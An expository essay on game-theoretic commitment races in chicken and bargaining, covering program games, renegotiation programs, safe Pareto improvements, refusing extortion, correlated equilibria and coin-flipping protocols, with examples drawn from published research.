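Kokotajlo argued that even clever agents might fail to choose a safer commitment, because the pressure to be early could make them commit before they are wise enough to choose well. He gave the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which could have gone badly if she had been able to bind herself to the threat. He thought the danger was greater for AI systems, which might bind themselves just by changing their own code. He wasn't certain the problem was serious, but thought it might be.

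### A simple race

Suppose A and B both race to commit. With probability c they commit simultaneously and crash. Otherwise each is equally likely to be first, and the first gets 4 and the other 1. Each player's average payoff is 2.5(1 − c).

If neither could commit, they would average 2 in the mixed equilibrium. Racing is worse than that for both players once c is above 20%. But a player who doesn't race against one who does gets only 1, so racing is still the better choice until c reaches 60%. With c at 40%, the choice looks like this:

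| | B doesn't race | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A doesn't race** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |

The race to commit is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, but when both race, both end up with less than if neither could commit.

The chance of a crash, c, depends on how long news of a commitment takes to arrive. If each player commits at a random moment in the same minute and the news takes six seconds, c is 19%. If they hurry and commit within the same 20 seconds, c rises to 51%.

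When a crash is worth −26, the mixed equilibrium gives each player about 2.9. Racing would leave both worse off than that even if they never committed simultaneously, but each would still race if c were below about 5%.

### Commitments that sometimes fail

Economists studied incompatible commitments long before this. In Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, two bargainers announce demands, and then each privately learns how much backing down would cost. According to the summary in Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), the bargainers may fail to agree, and if high costs are unlikely, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement.

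Weak commitments are dangerous because it is worth pressing for more when an opponent will probably back down, and both bargainers can reason this way.

The same thing happens in chicken. Suppose each attempt to commit succeeds with probability s, and the players fall back on the mixed equilibrium if neither succeeds. If B is trying to commit, a successful attempt by A has one of two effects:

- If B's attempt fails, A's payoff rises from 2 to 4.
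- If B's attempt succeeds, A's payoff falls from 1 to 0.

If B is trying, trying is therefore worthwhile for A when 2(1 − s) is more than s, which means s is below two-thirds. Trying is also worthwhile if B isn't, so both players try when s is below two-thirds. Each then averages 2 + s − 3s². When s is below one-third, this is slightly more than 2, because a lone success settles who yields. Between one-third and two-thirds, both players would be better off if neither could try.

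Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen (2008) found a harsher result for bargainers when trying to commit slightly lowers a bargainer's payoff. If attempts can fail, both bargainers try to commit to taking nearly everything, and they reach no deal if both succeed. Both may try even when attempts usually succeed. A bargainer who yields to a demand for everything gets nothing, so trying to commit risks little more than the small loss from the attempt. A driver who yields still gets 1, so a driver stops trying to commit once the other's attempt is likely enough to succeed.

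### Delaying commitments

Players could try to avoid a crash by making their commitments conditional. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, imagines two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Each could instead promise to withdraw its demand if the two demands turned out to conflict. But each might fear that the other would exploit this promise by demanding more. In chicken, the equivalent promise is to go straight unless the other player has committed, which gives the other player a reason to commit.

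Another proposal is to delay the moment at which commitments become binding. The players register their commitments with a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, which records who was first. Suppose A registers a commitment to go straight, and B does the same a second later, before hearing about A's:

1. Neither commitment binds for one minute.
2. During that minute, each player submits an encrypted decision to keep the commitment or withdraw it.
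3. Only B, who was second, may make the decision depend on A's. B chooses "withdraw if A keeps".
4. When the minute is over, the players reveal their decisions and the system enforces them. A goes straight and B yields.

Encryption matters because a player who could prove early that they would keep their commitment would start a new race. Under the protocol, anyone who learns a decision early can cancel the commitment, so players have no reason to show their decisions to an opponent. If each player is equally likely to be first, both average a payoff of 2.5 and they never crash.

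They may do even better if the payoffs are in money. B could offer to pay A 1.5 if both swerve, which would leave A with 4.5 and B with 1.5. Another rule lets A withdraw if B is bound to pay.

The protocol does not force the second player to give way. B could keep the commitment unconditionally and hope that A backs down. The protocol also works only if players cannot bind themselves just as convincingly outside it. A trusted go-between could defeat the encryption by promising to submit whatever decision a player had announced.

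### The Scheduling Game

In a program game, the players submit their code simultaneously, so neither can be first. They can still commit to incompatible demands if each misjudges what the other will submit. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, illustrate this with two people whose AI assistants are choosing a time for a meeting. They meet only if the assistants choose the same slot:

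| | B chooses slot 1 | B chooses slot 2 | B chooses slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A chooses slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A expects B to submit a sensible program, one that picks slot 2 unless A's program is "always slot 1", in which case it picks slot 1. That program gets B's preferred slot against opponents who yield and avoids a clash with one who never will. A's best reply is therefore "always slot 1". B reasons the same way and submits "always slot 2", so they never meet.

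Each player's belief is reasonable but wrong. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this situation a subjective equilibrium, in which each program is the best choice given what its player believes.

The equivalent program in chicken swerves against "always go straight" and goes straight against everything else. Suppose A expects B to submit one of these two programs. A's best choice is "always go straight" if A thinks the chance that B submits the responsive program is above one in four. If B thinks the same about A, both submit "always go straight" and crash.

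### Renegotiation programs

A renegotiation program contains a default program and a proposal for what to do if the defaults produce a bad outcome. It works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it runs its own default against that program.
2. If both renegotiate, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. It looks up the replacement that each program proposes for that outcome. A replacement must leave both players at least as well off.
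4. If the two replacements are the same, it plays its part in the new outcome. Otherwise it does what its default would have done.

Suppose both defaults are "always go straight" and both programs would replace a crash with a draw. Each player then gets 3 instead of 0 and can still get 4 against a program that yields.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player never expects to do worse by turning a program into a renegotiation program. If the players' proposals match, the player does at least as well as before, and if they don't, the outcome stays the same. The proof assumes that other programs don't punish a player just for being willing to renegotiate.

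However, the players may propose different replacements. A might want to replace the crash with an outcome in which B yields, while B wants the opposite. Because the proposals don't match, the players crash after all. Oesterheld and Conitzer, who introduced this kind of improvement, called this the selection problem.

### A guaranteed payoff

DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve the selection problem by letting each program propose a set of outcomes, and each set can depend on the other program's set. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players.

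They prove that, under certain assumptions, players are willing to go far enough to secure their worst efficient payoff. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. In chicken, every outcome except the crash is efficient, and each player's worst efficient payoff is the 1 they get by yielding.

Suppose the defaults lead to a crash. A adds to its set every outcome that gives B exactly 1 and A at least 1. B adds every outcome that gives A exactly 1 and B at least 1. The additions overlap where both get 1. The programs can arrange this with a shared random signal that makes both swerve one time in three and crash otherwise. If a crash were worth −26, they could both swerve 27 times in 29 and still average 1 each.

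A gives up no bargaining power by adding these outcomes, because B gets no more from them than by yielding. If A also accepted a draw after every crash, B could demand 4 at little risk, knowing that a clash would still give it 3.

The theorem assumes that B won't respond to A's additions by withdrawing other outcomes that A prefers. It also assumes that players add outcomes to their sets when they expect to lose nothing, and that each can read and verify the other's code. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that no stronger guarantee holds in general, because players with some beliefs will not improve on this one.

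The guarantee is modest in chicken, because a driver who always swerves also gets at least 1. But a driver who renegotiates can hold out for 4 without risking less than 1.

Renegotiation makes both players better off only if their demands stay the same, and knowing that they can renegotiate could change those demands. If both know that a crash will be replaced by an outcome worth 1 each, going straight is never worse than swerving, and it is better if the other player swerves. Both might therefore go straight and get 1 each, less than the 2 they would average in the mixed equilibrium.

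DiGiovanni discusses this danger in the 2026 agenda. One proposed safeguard is that a player's demand must not depend on whether the other player renegotiates. But a player could meet this condition and still demand 60% from everyone because they expect most opponents to renegotiate, even though they would demand only 50% from an opponent they knew would refuse. A stricter condition also rules this out, though researchers disagree about whether it is necessary.

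The agenda also reports a flaw in the 2025 algorithm, which offers the fallback to any program that renegotiates in the required way. An opponent therefore has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. DiGiovanni thinks a conditional offer would fix this but has not confirmed it formally.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Renegotiation is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how players bargain that leaves everyone at least as well off, no matter how they would have bargained without it. The players don't have to agree on what is fair or on what would otherwise have happened.

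Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced the idea with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative, who can demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army. If both sides are armed, they are playing chicken:

| | B demands | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **A refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

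If neither side is armed, the payoffs are the same except that conflicting demands give each country 1, because there is no war. But a country with an army can invade one without, so each country individually is always better off arming.

The countries can avoid war by telling their representatives to stay unarmed but to treat a clash of demands as if it were worth −3. Each country's instruction applies only if the other gives the same one. The new game has the same structure as the old one, so the representatives should make the same demands as before, but if both demand the desert, there is no war.

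In the mixed equilibrium, each representative demands the desert one time in four. The instructions would then raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the countries don't need to know these probabilities, because the instructions leave them at least as well off whatever their representatives do. They only have to assume that their representatives avoid any action that is always worse than another, and play games with the same structure in the same way.

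The method needs a harmless outcome to stand in for war, and ordinary chicken doesn't have one. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) examines whether side payments can help. By the paper's test, payments between the two players cannot produce a safe improvement in the running example. A draw already has the highest total payoff, so the players' payoffs of 3 cannot both rise. To preserve the structure of the game, the other payoffs would have to move toward or away from 3 in proportion to their distance from it, so raising the 0 and the 1 would lower the 4.

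An outside investor can solve this if the payoffs are in money. The players agree that they will both swerve in reality, and play chicken only by writing "swerve" or "straight" on paper. They then use payments to give each player what those choices would have earned in the real game, and the investor gets whatever is left of the total of 6:

| What they write | A gets | B gets | The investor gets |
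|---|---|---|---|
| **Both write "swerve"** | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Only A writes "straight"** | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **Only B writes "straight"** | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| **Both write "straight"** | 0 | 0 | 6 |

An investor who expects the mixed equilibrium would pay up to 2 for this, the average of the last column over four equally likely outcomes. If the players split the money, each averages 3 instead of 2. They gain at any price above zero, as long as the sale doesn't change how they play. The players must therefore make no other commitments before the sale, so the scheme is too late for a driver who has already thrown away the wheel.

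These schemes also depend on players being able to trust each other's commitments. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe improvements when players can verify only afterwards whether a promise was kept.

### Would capable agents solve the problem?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum post, argues that superintelligent agents would have no reason to rush, because an agent only needs to commit before reading the other's commitment and can refuse to look until it has thought things through.

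The post also proposes a way to limit the damage if two such agents make incompatible demands. For example, if each demands 51% of a pie, each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%. They would each get 20% if both demanded 60%, and nothing if both demanded two-thirds, so they have to guess each other's demands fairly well. A driver in chicken cannot demand slightly less, so the rule doesn't help in that game.

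Within days, the post's author reported a "potentially fatal flaw". An agent might add an exception to its policy and yield to any player who became stubborn without knowing about the exception. This seems harmless, because the exception cannot have encouraged that player to become stubborn. But if enough agents reason this way, stubbornness again benefits players who don't know that it will. A commenter had already given a different reason to expect fair outcomes, that refusing unfair offers discourages players from deciding to become stubborn. The author came to think that this explanation might be better, but was less certain that such races end fairly.

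DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but thinks that they or their developers might rule them out by mistake. For example, a developer might forbid an AI from changing its goals without human approval, to keep it under control. If a war then killed everyone who could approve, the AI could not adopt a "surrogate goal", a harmless extra goal that an enemy could threaten instead of something that matters.

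The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published the agenda, plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out such improvements. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how the tests might work. The center estimates that the equivalent of about two and a half people work full-time on safe Pareto improvements.

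## What does refusing extortion mean when the game is symmetric?

People facing a bully are often advised never to give in to threats. The argument for this concerns policies rather than single decisions. If A knows that B gives in, A gains by threatening B. If A knows that B always refuses, A gains nothing from a threat and carrying it out leaves A worse off, so A has no reason to make it. B may lose heavily when someone makes a threat anyway, but should face few threats if B is known to refuse.

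*Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in to extortion encourages others to extort, while a successful ordinary bargain doesn't encourage anyone to do harm. This may be why many people feel so strongly that they should not give in to extortion. Carrying out a threat also affects the threatener's reputation. It makes later threats more credible and can earn respect in the mafia or at school, but in most settings it probably does the threatener more harm than good.

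In chicken, it isn't obvious who is threatening whom. A player who goes straight is both demanding that the other swerve and refusing the other's demand to swerve. If both follow the advice to refuse extortion, they crash, and each can sincerely call the other the extortionist.

Some policies in earlier sections refuse without demanding anything. DUPOC never yields, but two DUPOCs both swerve and get 3 each. This works because each can verify that the other will swerve, and both treat the draw as the normal outcome. Players who can't verify this, or who assume a different normal outcome, need another way to tell a demand from a refusal.

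### Extortion and baselines

Extortion is a demand backed by a threat that, if carried out, would harm the threatener and leave the other party worse off than their baseline, which is what they would have had without the threat. A baker who asks $3 for a loaf is bargaining, because a customer who refuses is no worse off than before. If a man demands $3 from the baker not to break the shop window, he is extorting, because the baker loses a window by refusing.

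A threat differs from a warning in that carrying it out leaves the threatener worse off. A bank repossesses a house when the owner stops paying because it wants to recover its money. It would do so even if the warning had no effect on anyone, so an owner who refused to give in would lose the house.

The baker's baseline is easy to find, since it is what would have happened if the man had never come by. The same test doesn't work for two drivers on a narrow road. Each would have had a clear run if the other had stayed at home, so by that test each is harming the other.

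The prisoner's dilemma has a more useful baseline than chicken. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) considered a four-round version in which two players get 8 each if both always defect and 12 each if both always cooperate. Suppose the other player will accept only a deal that gives B 9 and the other player 14. B would gain 1 by accepting, but Yudkowsky thought B should refuse, because anyone who could read B's code would otherwise offer B only deals like this one. Both players know they will get 8 each without a deal, since defecting is the best reply to either action. Chicken has no such action, so the players can disagree even about what happens without a deal.

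### Three attempts to supply a baseline

One test for extortion is to consider what A would do if B couldn't respond. If A would swerve, A is going straight only because B gives way, and B should refuse. If A would go straight anyway, refusing can't change A's behavior, and B may as well swerve, as B would for a boulder rolling down the road.

The test is inconclusive in chicken. If B couldn't respond, A would go straight whenever A thought B would probably swerve. Whether A counts as an extortionist therefore depends on what A expected B to do, and A can apply the same test to B.

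If B swerves for anything that will go straight whatever B does, A has a reason to hire an aggressive driver who will do that. To remove this incentive, B would have to swerve for a natural boulder but not for one that somebody had pushed expecting B to swerve, and B often can't tell which kind it is.

A second approach uses a fair split as the baseline. In the standing example, this could be the draw, which gives each driver 3, or a fair coin toss to decide who yields, which gives each an average of 2.5. The draw is better for both, but it isn't stable unless the drivers can read each other's code.

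People may also disagree about what is fair. Payoffs have no natural common scale, because multiplying all of B's payoffs by ten changes none of B's choices. Yudkowsky took a fair outcome as given and asked how to defend it. A fair coin avoids the problem of scale, since it gives each player the midpoint between their own payoffs for yielding and winning, whatever the units. But a driver taking a patient to the hospital could still object that an even chance is unfair.

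The third baseline is prior ownership. If the road belongs to B, A makes a demand by going straight, and B only refuses it by doing the same. This settles many everyday disputes, but it doesn't help when the dispute is about ownership itself, as with the two countries that both claim an oil-rich desert. It can also move the race to an earlier stage, because whoever occupies the desert first becomes the defender.

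The choice of baseline decides who is extorting whom:

| Baseline | B's payoff at the baseline | Is A extorting B by going straight? |
|---|---|---|
| **What B can secure alone** | 1 | No, because B still gets 1 by yielding |
| **A has the right of way** | 1 | No, and B would be extorting A by going straight |
| **A fair coin decides who yields** | 2.5 | Yes, unless A won the toss |
| **Both swerve** | 3 | Yes |
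| **B has the right of way** | 4 | Yes |

### Deciding as if nothing had happened yet

Refusing is hard to justify once A has committed, because B then gets 1 by swerving and 0 by going straight. Updateless decision-making is an attempt to justify refusing. An updateless player picks the policy that does best on average, given what it believed before learning what the other player had done, and follows that policy even if another action would now be better.

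The standard illustration is a bet on a fair coin. If it lands heads, a reliable predictor asks the player for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the player $1,000, but only if the player would have paid on heads. Paying after heads gains the player nothing, but a policy of paying averages (1,000 − 100)/2 = $450, so an updateless player pays.

The same reasoning implies that B should go straight against a committed A. If A knows B's policy, A will commit when that policy is to swerve, but not when it is to go straight. B doesn't need to throw away the steering wheel or avoid looking at A, because what B sees won't change the policy.

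But A can be updateless too. Each then chooses as if moving first and expects the other to respond. Suppose that each, before learning anything, thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will swerve. Because this is above one half, both go straight and crash. DiGiovanni makes this objection in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). Players who refuse to let their decisions depend on each other's demands are playing the ordinary game of chicken, where neither sees the other's choice.

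Critics also point out that an updateless policy is only as good as the beliefs behind it. B could form better beliefs by studying A before settling on a policy, but the more B's policy depends on what B learns about A, the more A can gain by being stubborn. B can't avoid this by learning everything and then deciding what to ignore, because a sensible decision about what to ignore would also depend on what B had learned. On this view, a player has to weigh the benefits of learning against the bargaining power that comes from not responding, and no general rule determines how much to learn.

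Defenders reply that an updateless player never has a reason to avoid information, since the player reacts to each new fact as their earlier self would have wanted. This addresses the worry that knowledge might harm the player who has it, but not the worry that two such players might start with incompatible expectations. In a more flexible version, the player does what a wiser earlier self would have chosen. DiGiovanni accepts that this would prevent careless commitments, such as those of a player who had never thought of tossing a coin. It would not remove the incentive to demand more from an opponent who will probably give way.

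Two players who share a decision theory may still choose differently if they describe the situation differently or pay attention to different evidence about each other.

### Refusing some of the time

Like the punishment of a stubborn program, a refusal can be partial. In Yudkowsky's four-round example, suppose the other player sincerely believes that a fair deal is 11 for B and 13 for themselves. B refuses that deal but accepts one that gives 10 to B and 11 to the other player. The other player gets less than the 12 that B would have agreed to at the start, so claiming a larger share hasn't helped them. Both still do better than the 8 each would get without a deal.

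A driver can't offer a slightly worse deal directly, but can create one on average by randomizing. Yudkowsky's later version of the idea does this in the ultimatum game. If a proposer with $10 offers $4 instead of $5, the responder accepts with a probability slightly less than 5/6. The proposer then averages slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5, and so gains nothing by making the low offer. The responder averages about $3.33, but would get nothing by always refusing.

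In chicken, suppose A has committed to going straight. If B goes straight with probability q and otherwise yields, A averages 4(1 − q) and B averages 1 − q. To refuse the extortion, B picks q so that A averages what it would have got at the baseline. If the baseline is a fair coin flip, which gives A an average of 2.5, then 4(1 − q) = 2.5 and q is 3/8. B then averages 5/8, which is 3/8 less than the 1 it would get by yielding.

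| B's policy against a committed A | Chance that B goes straight | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always yield** | 0% | 4 | 1 |
| **Hold A to the draw** | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
| **Hold A to a fair coin** | 37.5% | 2.5 | 0.625 |
| **Hold A to the mixed equilibrium** | 50% | 2 | 0.5 |
| **Never yield** | 100% | 0 | 0 |

B has to go straight slightly more often than the table shows, so that A does worse by committing instead of merely breaking even.

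When a crash is worth −26 to both, a 5% chance of one is enough to hold A's average payoff to 2.5, since 4 − (30 × 0.05) = 2.5. But refusing lowers B's average payoff by 27 × 0.05 = 1.35, more than three times as much as before, to −0.35.

Whether B should refuse depends on how many opponents take B's policy into account. Suppose some opponents go straight regardless. The others go straight if B is known to yield, and accept a fair coin if B is known to refuse. A B who always yields gets 1 from everyone. Refusing does better than that as long as the share of opponents who go straight regardless stays below these limits:

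| | Crash worth 0 to both | Crash worth −26 to both |
|---|---|---|
| **B never yields** | 60% | 5% |
| **B refuses just often enough to hold A to 2.5** | 80% | 53% |

Partial refusal matters most when a crash would be catastrophic. Flat refusal is then worthwhile only if no more than one in twenty opponents won't respond, while partial refusal remains worthwhile up to about one in two.

B needs to know A's payoffs to do this calculation. If winning is worth 10 to A instead of 4, a fair coin gives A an average of 5.5, but committing against a B who goes straight 37.5% of the time gives A an average of 6.25. B would have to go straight 45% of the time to remove A's gain from committing.

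B also has to obey the random draw, even when it comes up "go straight" and B would rather swerve. B therefore needs a program that A can read, or a device that B can't override, like Schelling's roulette wheel.

Players can also mistake what the other is demanding. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) models a player who claims resources and a responder who sees the claim only imperfectly before accepting or contesting it. They sometimes end up in conflict even though each knows the other's preferences, and noisier observation makes conflict more likely. If they play repeatedly, the responder can deter aggressive claims when the claimant sees the same signal as the responder, but deterrence may be impossible when only the responder sees it. In chicken, if A doesn't know what B saw, A may be unable to tell whether B's refusal was justified or aggressive.

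### When the players disagree about fairness

Suppose A thinks it deserves better odds than an even coin, perhaps because A is in more of a hurry. A proposes a coin that lets A win 60% of the time, which would give A an average of 2.8 and B 2.2. B thinks A should get 2.5, so B accepts with probability 2.5/2.8, or about 89%. Otherwise B goes straight and they crash. As a result, A averages 2.5 and B averages 1.96.

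| A's claim | What the claim leaves B | Chance that B refuses | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2.5** | 2.5 | 0% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| **2.8** | 2.2 | 11% | 2.5 | 1.96 |
| **3.4** | 1.6 | 26% | 2.5 | 1.18 |
| **4** | 1 | 37.5% | 2.5 | 0.63 |

A small disagreement leads to few crashes, which is the main advantage over flat refusal if A's claim is an honest mistake. But compared with a fair coin, A loses nothing, while B loses 0.54 when A claims 2.8 and 1.87 when A claims 4. B can make A lose a little too by refusing slightly more often.

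The result also depends on who proposes. If B proposes the even coin, A thinks B deserves only 2.2 and refuses 12% of the time by the same rule. Both then average 2.2. Each player does better when their own coin is proposed, so they may compete to propose first.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested giving each player what the other thinks that player deserves. A would get 2.5 and B 2.2. The players could produce these averages by letting A win 52% of the time and B 42%, and crashing 6% of the time. This wastes less, but neither player's own payoff depends on how much they allow the other. Another commenter objected that even a slightly spiteful player would allow the other as little as possible. A small penalty for each step away from fairness would restore the incentive to be reasonable. *Cooperative Oracles* gives a formal version of Yudkowsky's idea, in which each player has their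 own "fair set" of outcomes they do not regard as exploitation.

### Is partial refusal stable?

If two players can read each other's policies and agree that a fair coin is the baseline, neither has a reason to stop using it. Neither gains by claiming more, because the other's refusals would take away the gain, so neither ever has to refuse.

But partial refusal would protect almost any other baseline just as well, so a bully can use it as easily as the bully's victim. Suppose A sincerely believes that A deserves 4 and B deserves 1. Under the same rule, A accepts a fair coin flip only 40% of the time, which holds B to an average of 2.5 × 0.4 = 1.

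DiGiovanni argues that refusing unfair demands in this way solves the problem only if nearly everyone adopts the same policy, or if the other player picks the best response to it. B can't count on A to pick the best response, because B didn't choose its own policy by responding to A's. A may have reasoned the same way and committed to a high demand, expecting most opponents to comply.

DiGiovanni still expects aggressive demands to be uncommon, because a wider range of opponents will accept a fair demand. This seems plausible for people, whose sense of fairness evolved among others with a similar sense. He is less confident about AI systems whose values differ from ours, since some may think the chance of exploiting others is worth the risk of conflict.

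A player may also refuse to join a scheme that makes disagreements less damaging, because an opponent with less to fear from a dispute may demand more, as with renegotiation programs. The opponent could promise not to raise its demands, but DiGiovanni notes that it would have to prove what it would have demanded without the scheme, which might be harder to verify than most promises.

When A has committed and won't respond, B's refusal can't change A's choice in that game. B loses 3/8 on average by refusing and gains nothing unless later opponents know about it. If A's next targets are other people, each of them would rather someone else refused, just as each would rather someone else punished stubborn programs.

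## Can transparent players share a coin or take turns?

A driver who refuses extortion at random will sometimes crash. The drivers can avoid this by using a coin they both see to decide who yields. If A goes straight on heads and B goes straight on tails, each averages (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, compared with 2 in the mixed equilibrium.

If one driver follows the coin flip, the other gains nothing by deviating, because heads and tails each lead to one of the two equilibria in which one driver yields and the other goes straight.

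This is a simple example of a correlated equilibrium, an idea the mathematician Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A shared random signal assigns each player an action, and neither gains by deviating as long as the other follows the signal.

### Private signals

The drivers can do better than 2.5 if each keeps part of the signal private. Suppose a dealer shuffles three cards, one marked "go straight" and two marked "swerve". Each driver gets one card, and the third stays face down on the table. The "go straight" card is equally likely to go to A, go to B, or stay on the table, in which case both swerve. Each driver averages (4 + 1 + 3)/3 = 8/3, or about 2.67.

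| A's card | What A can infer about B's card | A's average from obeying | A's average from disobeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Go straight** | It reads "swerve" | 4 | 3 |
| **Swerve** | It is equally likely to read either | 2 | 2 |

A driver with a "swerve" card gets the same average payoff by obeying or disobeying. The dealer can give drivers a reason to obey by dealing two "swerve" cards slightly less often. If both drivers are told to swerve 30% of the time, and each is told to swerve alone 35% of the time, a driver with a "swerve" card averages 1.92 by obeying and 1.85 by disobeying. Each driver's overall average falls only to 2.65.

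The cards have to stay private. If A saw that both cards read "swerve", A would go straight and get 4.

With the standing payoffs, a scheme is a correlated equilibrium if each of the two outcomes in which only one driver yields is at least as likely as the draw and at least as likely as the crash. The draw can therefore happen at most one time in three, and no such scheme can give both drivers more than 8/3. Some correlated equilibria are worse for both drivers. If the crash and the two outcomes in which only one driver yields each happen one time in three, each driver averages only 5/3, yet neither gains by disobeying alone.

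When a crash is worth −26, disobeying a "swerve" card is much more dangerous, so the outcome in which both drivers swerve can be up to 27 times as likely as each outcome in which only one does. At that limit, each driver averages about 2.97. The public coin still gives 2.5, which is less than the 2.93 of the mixed equilibrium. The coin makes exactly one driver yield every time, while in the mixed equilibrium the drivers fear a crash so much that both nearly always swerve.

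### Do people follow the signal?

Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, had 192 people, mostly students, play chicken for 40 rounds with changing opponents. Winning was worth 9 points, a draw 7, yielding 3 and a crash 0. In half of the rounds, a computer privately recommended an action to each player. Everyone knew how often the computer would recommend each pair of actions, and each group of players saw only one scheme:

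| Scheme | Average if everyone obeys | How often players obeyed | Expected if they ignored the advice | Crashes | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fair coin decides who yields** | 6 | 67% | 50% | 11% | 5.65 |
| **Three equally likely outcomes, as with the cards** | 6.33 | 73% | 53% | 14% | 5.44 |
| **Crash 20% of the time, otherwise one yields** | 4.8 | 54% | 48% | 19% | 5.18 |
| **Both swerve 80% of the time, otherwise one yields** | 6.8 | 60% | 58% | 17% | 5.35 |
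| **No recommendations** | – | – | – | 16% | 5.39 |

Players followed the coin and the three-outcome scheme much more often than chance would predict. They mostly ignored the scheme with recommended crashes, although it is a correlated equilibrium. The scheme that usually recommends a draw is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to swerve can expect the other to swerve too, and so gains by going straight. By the last five rounds, players obeyed its advice to swerve only 54% of the time. This suggests they were not following advice just to please the experimenters.

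The gains were small, and the differences in average payoffs between the four schemes were not statistically significant. Even with the coin, players earned less than the 6 points they could have had.

Much of the trouble with the coin came from players' caution. They obeyed 78% of the recommendations to swerve but only 57% of the recommendations to go straight. When a player was told to go straight, the opponent swerved 78% of the time, so going straight would have averaged about 7 points and swerving about 6.1.

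An earlier experiment, reported in Cason and Sharma's *Recommended play and correlated equilibria* (2007), helps explain the caution. People in a hawk-dove game were also reluctant to follow certain recommendations, but they followed them when playing against robots that always obeyed, even when another person received the robot's earnings. The obstacle therefore seems to have been doubt about whether the other player would obey, rather than reluctance to take more than another person. Players who can read each other's programs can check whether the other will obey.

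### Tossing a coin by telephone

The players also need a coin they both trust. In *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, Blum (1981) imagined a divorced couple in different cities who want to decide who gets the car. If one tosses a coin and reports the result by phone, the other has no reason to believe it.

They can make a fair coin together:

1. A and B each secretly pick 0 or 1.
2. Each sends the other their number under a seal, so that the receiver can't read it and the sender can't change it.
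3. Both open the seals. If the sum is even, A goes straight and B yields. If it is odd, B goes straight and A yields.

If A picks at random, the sum is equally likely to be even or odd whatever B does, so A doesn't have to trust B. The same is true for B. Game theorists call this a jointly controlled lottery.

In Blum's version, only A needs a seal, which is mathematical, and B guesses aloud what is under it. B supplies a 160-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. A picks a number, squares it, divides the square by B's number and sends B the remainder. Several starting numbers would give the same remainder, half of one kind and half of another, so B can't tell from it which kind A picked. B guesses the kind, and A reveals the starting number so that B can check.

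To cheat, A would have to find a starting number of the other kind with the same remainder. Doing so would reveal the two primes, and Blum assumed that even 1,000 of the best computers of the time working together could not find them within five years.

A still knows the result before B does and can refuse to open the seal after losing. Blum dealt with this by having the players sign their messages, so that a judge could force them to finish. Drivers in a standoff have no judge, but they can agree that a player who refuses to open the seal loses the toss. They should not toss again instead, because if A could refuse just once, A would win 75% of the time and average 3.25.

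### Coins in source code

When programs can read each other, there is also the problem that B's program can see any number in A's code. If B's program could read A's number before choosing its own, B would win every toss.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) avoids this by limiting what a program can react to. Each player submits a program with three parts: the name of a lottery, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both programs name the same lottery, they add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to pick the outcome. If the lotteries differ, each program takes its fallback action, which in chicken is to go straight.

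Suppose both devices specify a fair coin, with A going straight if the result is below 0.5 and B going straight otherwise. A's number is 0.62 and B's is 0.71. They add up to 1.33, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.33, so A goes straight and B yields. If either player picks their number at random, the result is random, and neither can adjust their number after seeing the other's. Ordinary programs could follow the same rule by accepting only an opponent whose code is identical to theirs except for the number.

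The numbers can even be public if they are hard to interpret. In a contract that Kalai and colleagues describe, each player submits a large integer with either two or three prime factors, and the result depends on whether the two integers have the same number of prime factors. Only the player who chose an integer can easily tell how many it has, and that player can prove it later by revealing the factors.

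In the standing example, readable programs don't need a coin to do well, because they can both swerve and get 3 each. A coin helps when this draw is worth less than an even chance of winning or losing. Suppose a draw is worth only 2. If the programs choose independently, they do best for both players when each goes straight one time in six, which gives each an average of about 2.08. A shared coin gives each an average of 2.5.

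*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives programs that simulate each other a shared list of random numbers. Each program works as follows:

1. It counts how many numbers come before the first one that is below a small threshold.
2. If there are none, it acts immediately.
3. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, itself included, on shortened copies of the list with one or more numbers missing from the front. It then chooses an action based on what they did.

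Because every simulation uses a shorter list, the chain eventually ends. The programs can also use the list as a coin. They can sustain any average payoffs that a shared lottery can produce, as long as each player gets more than their punishment level.

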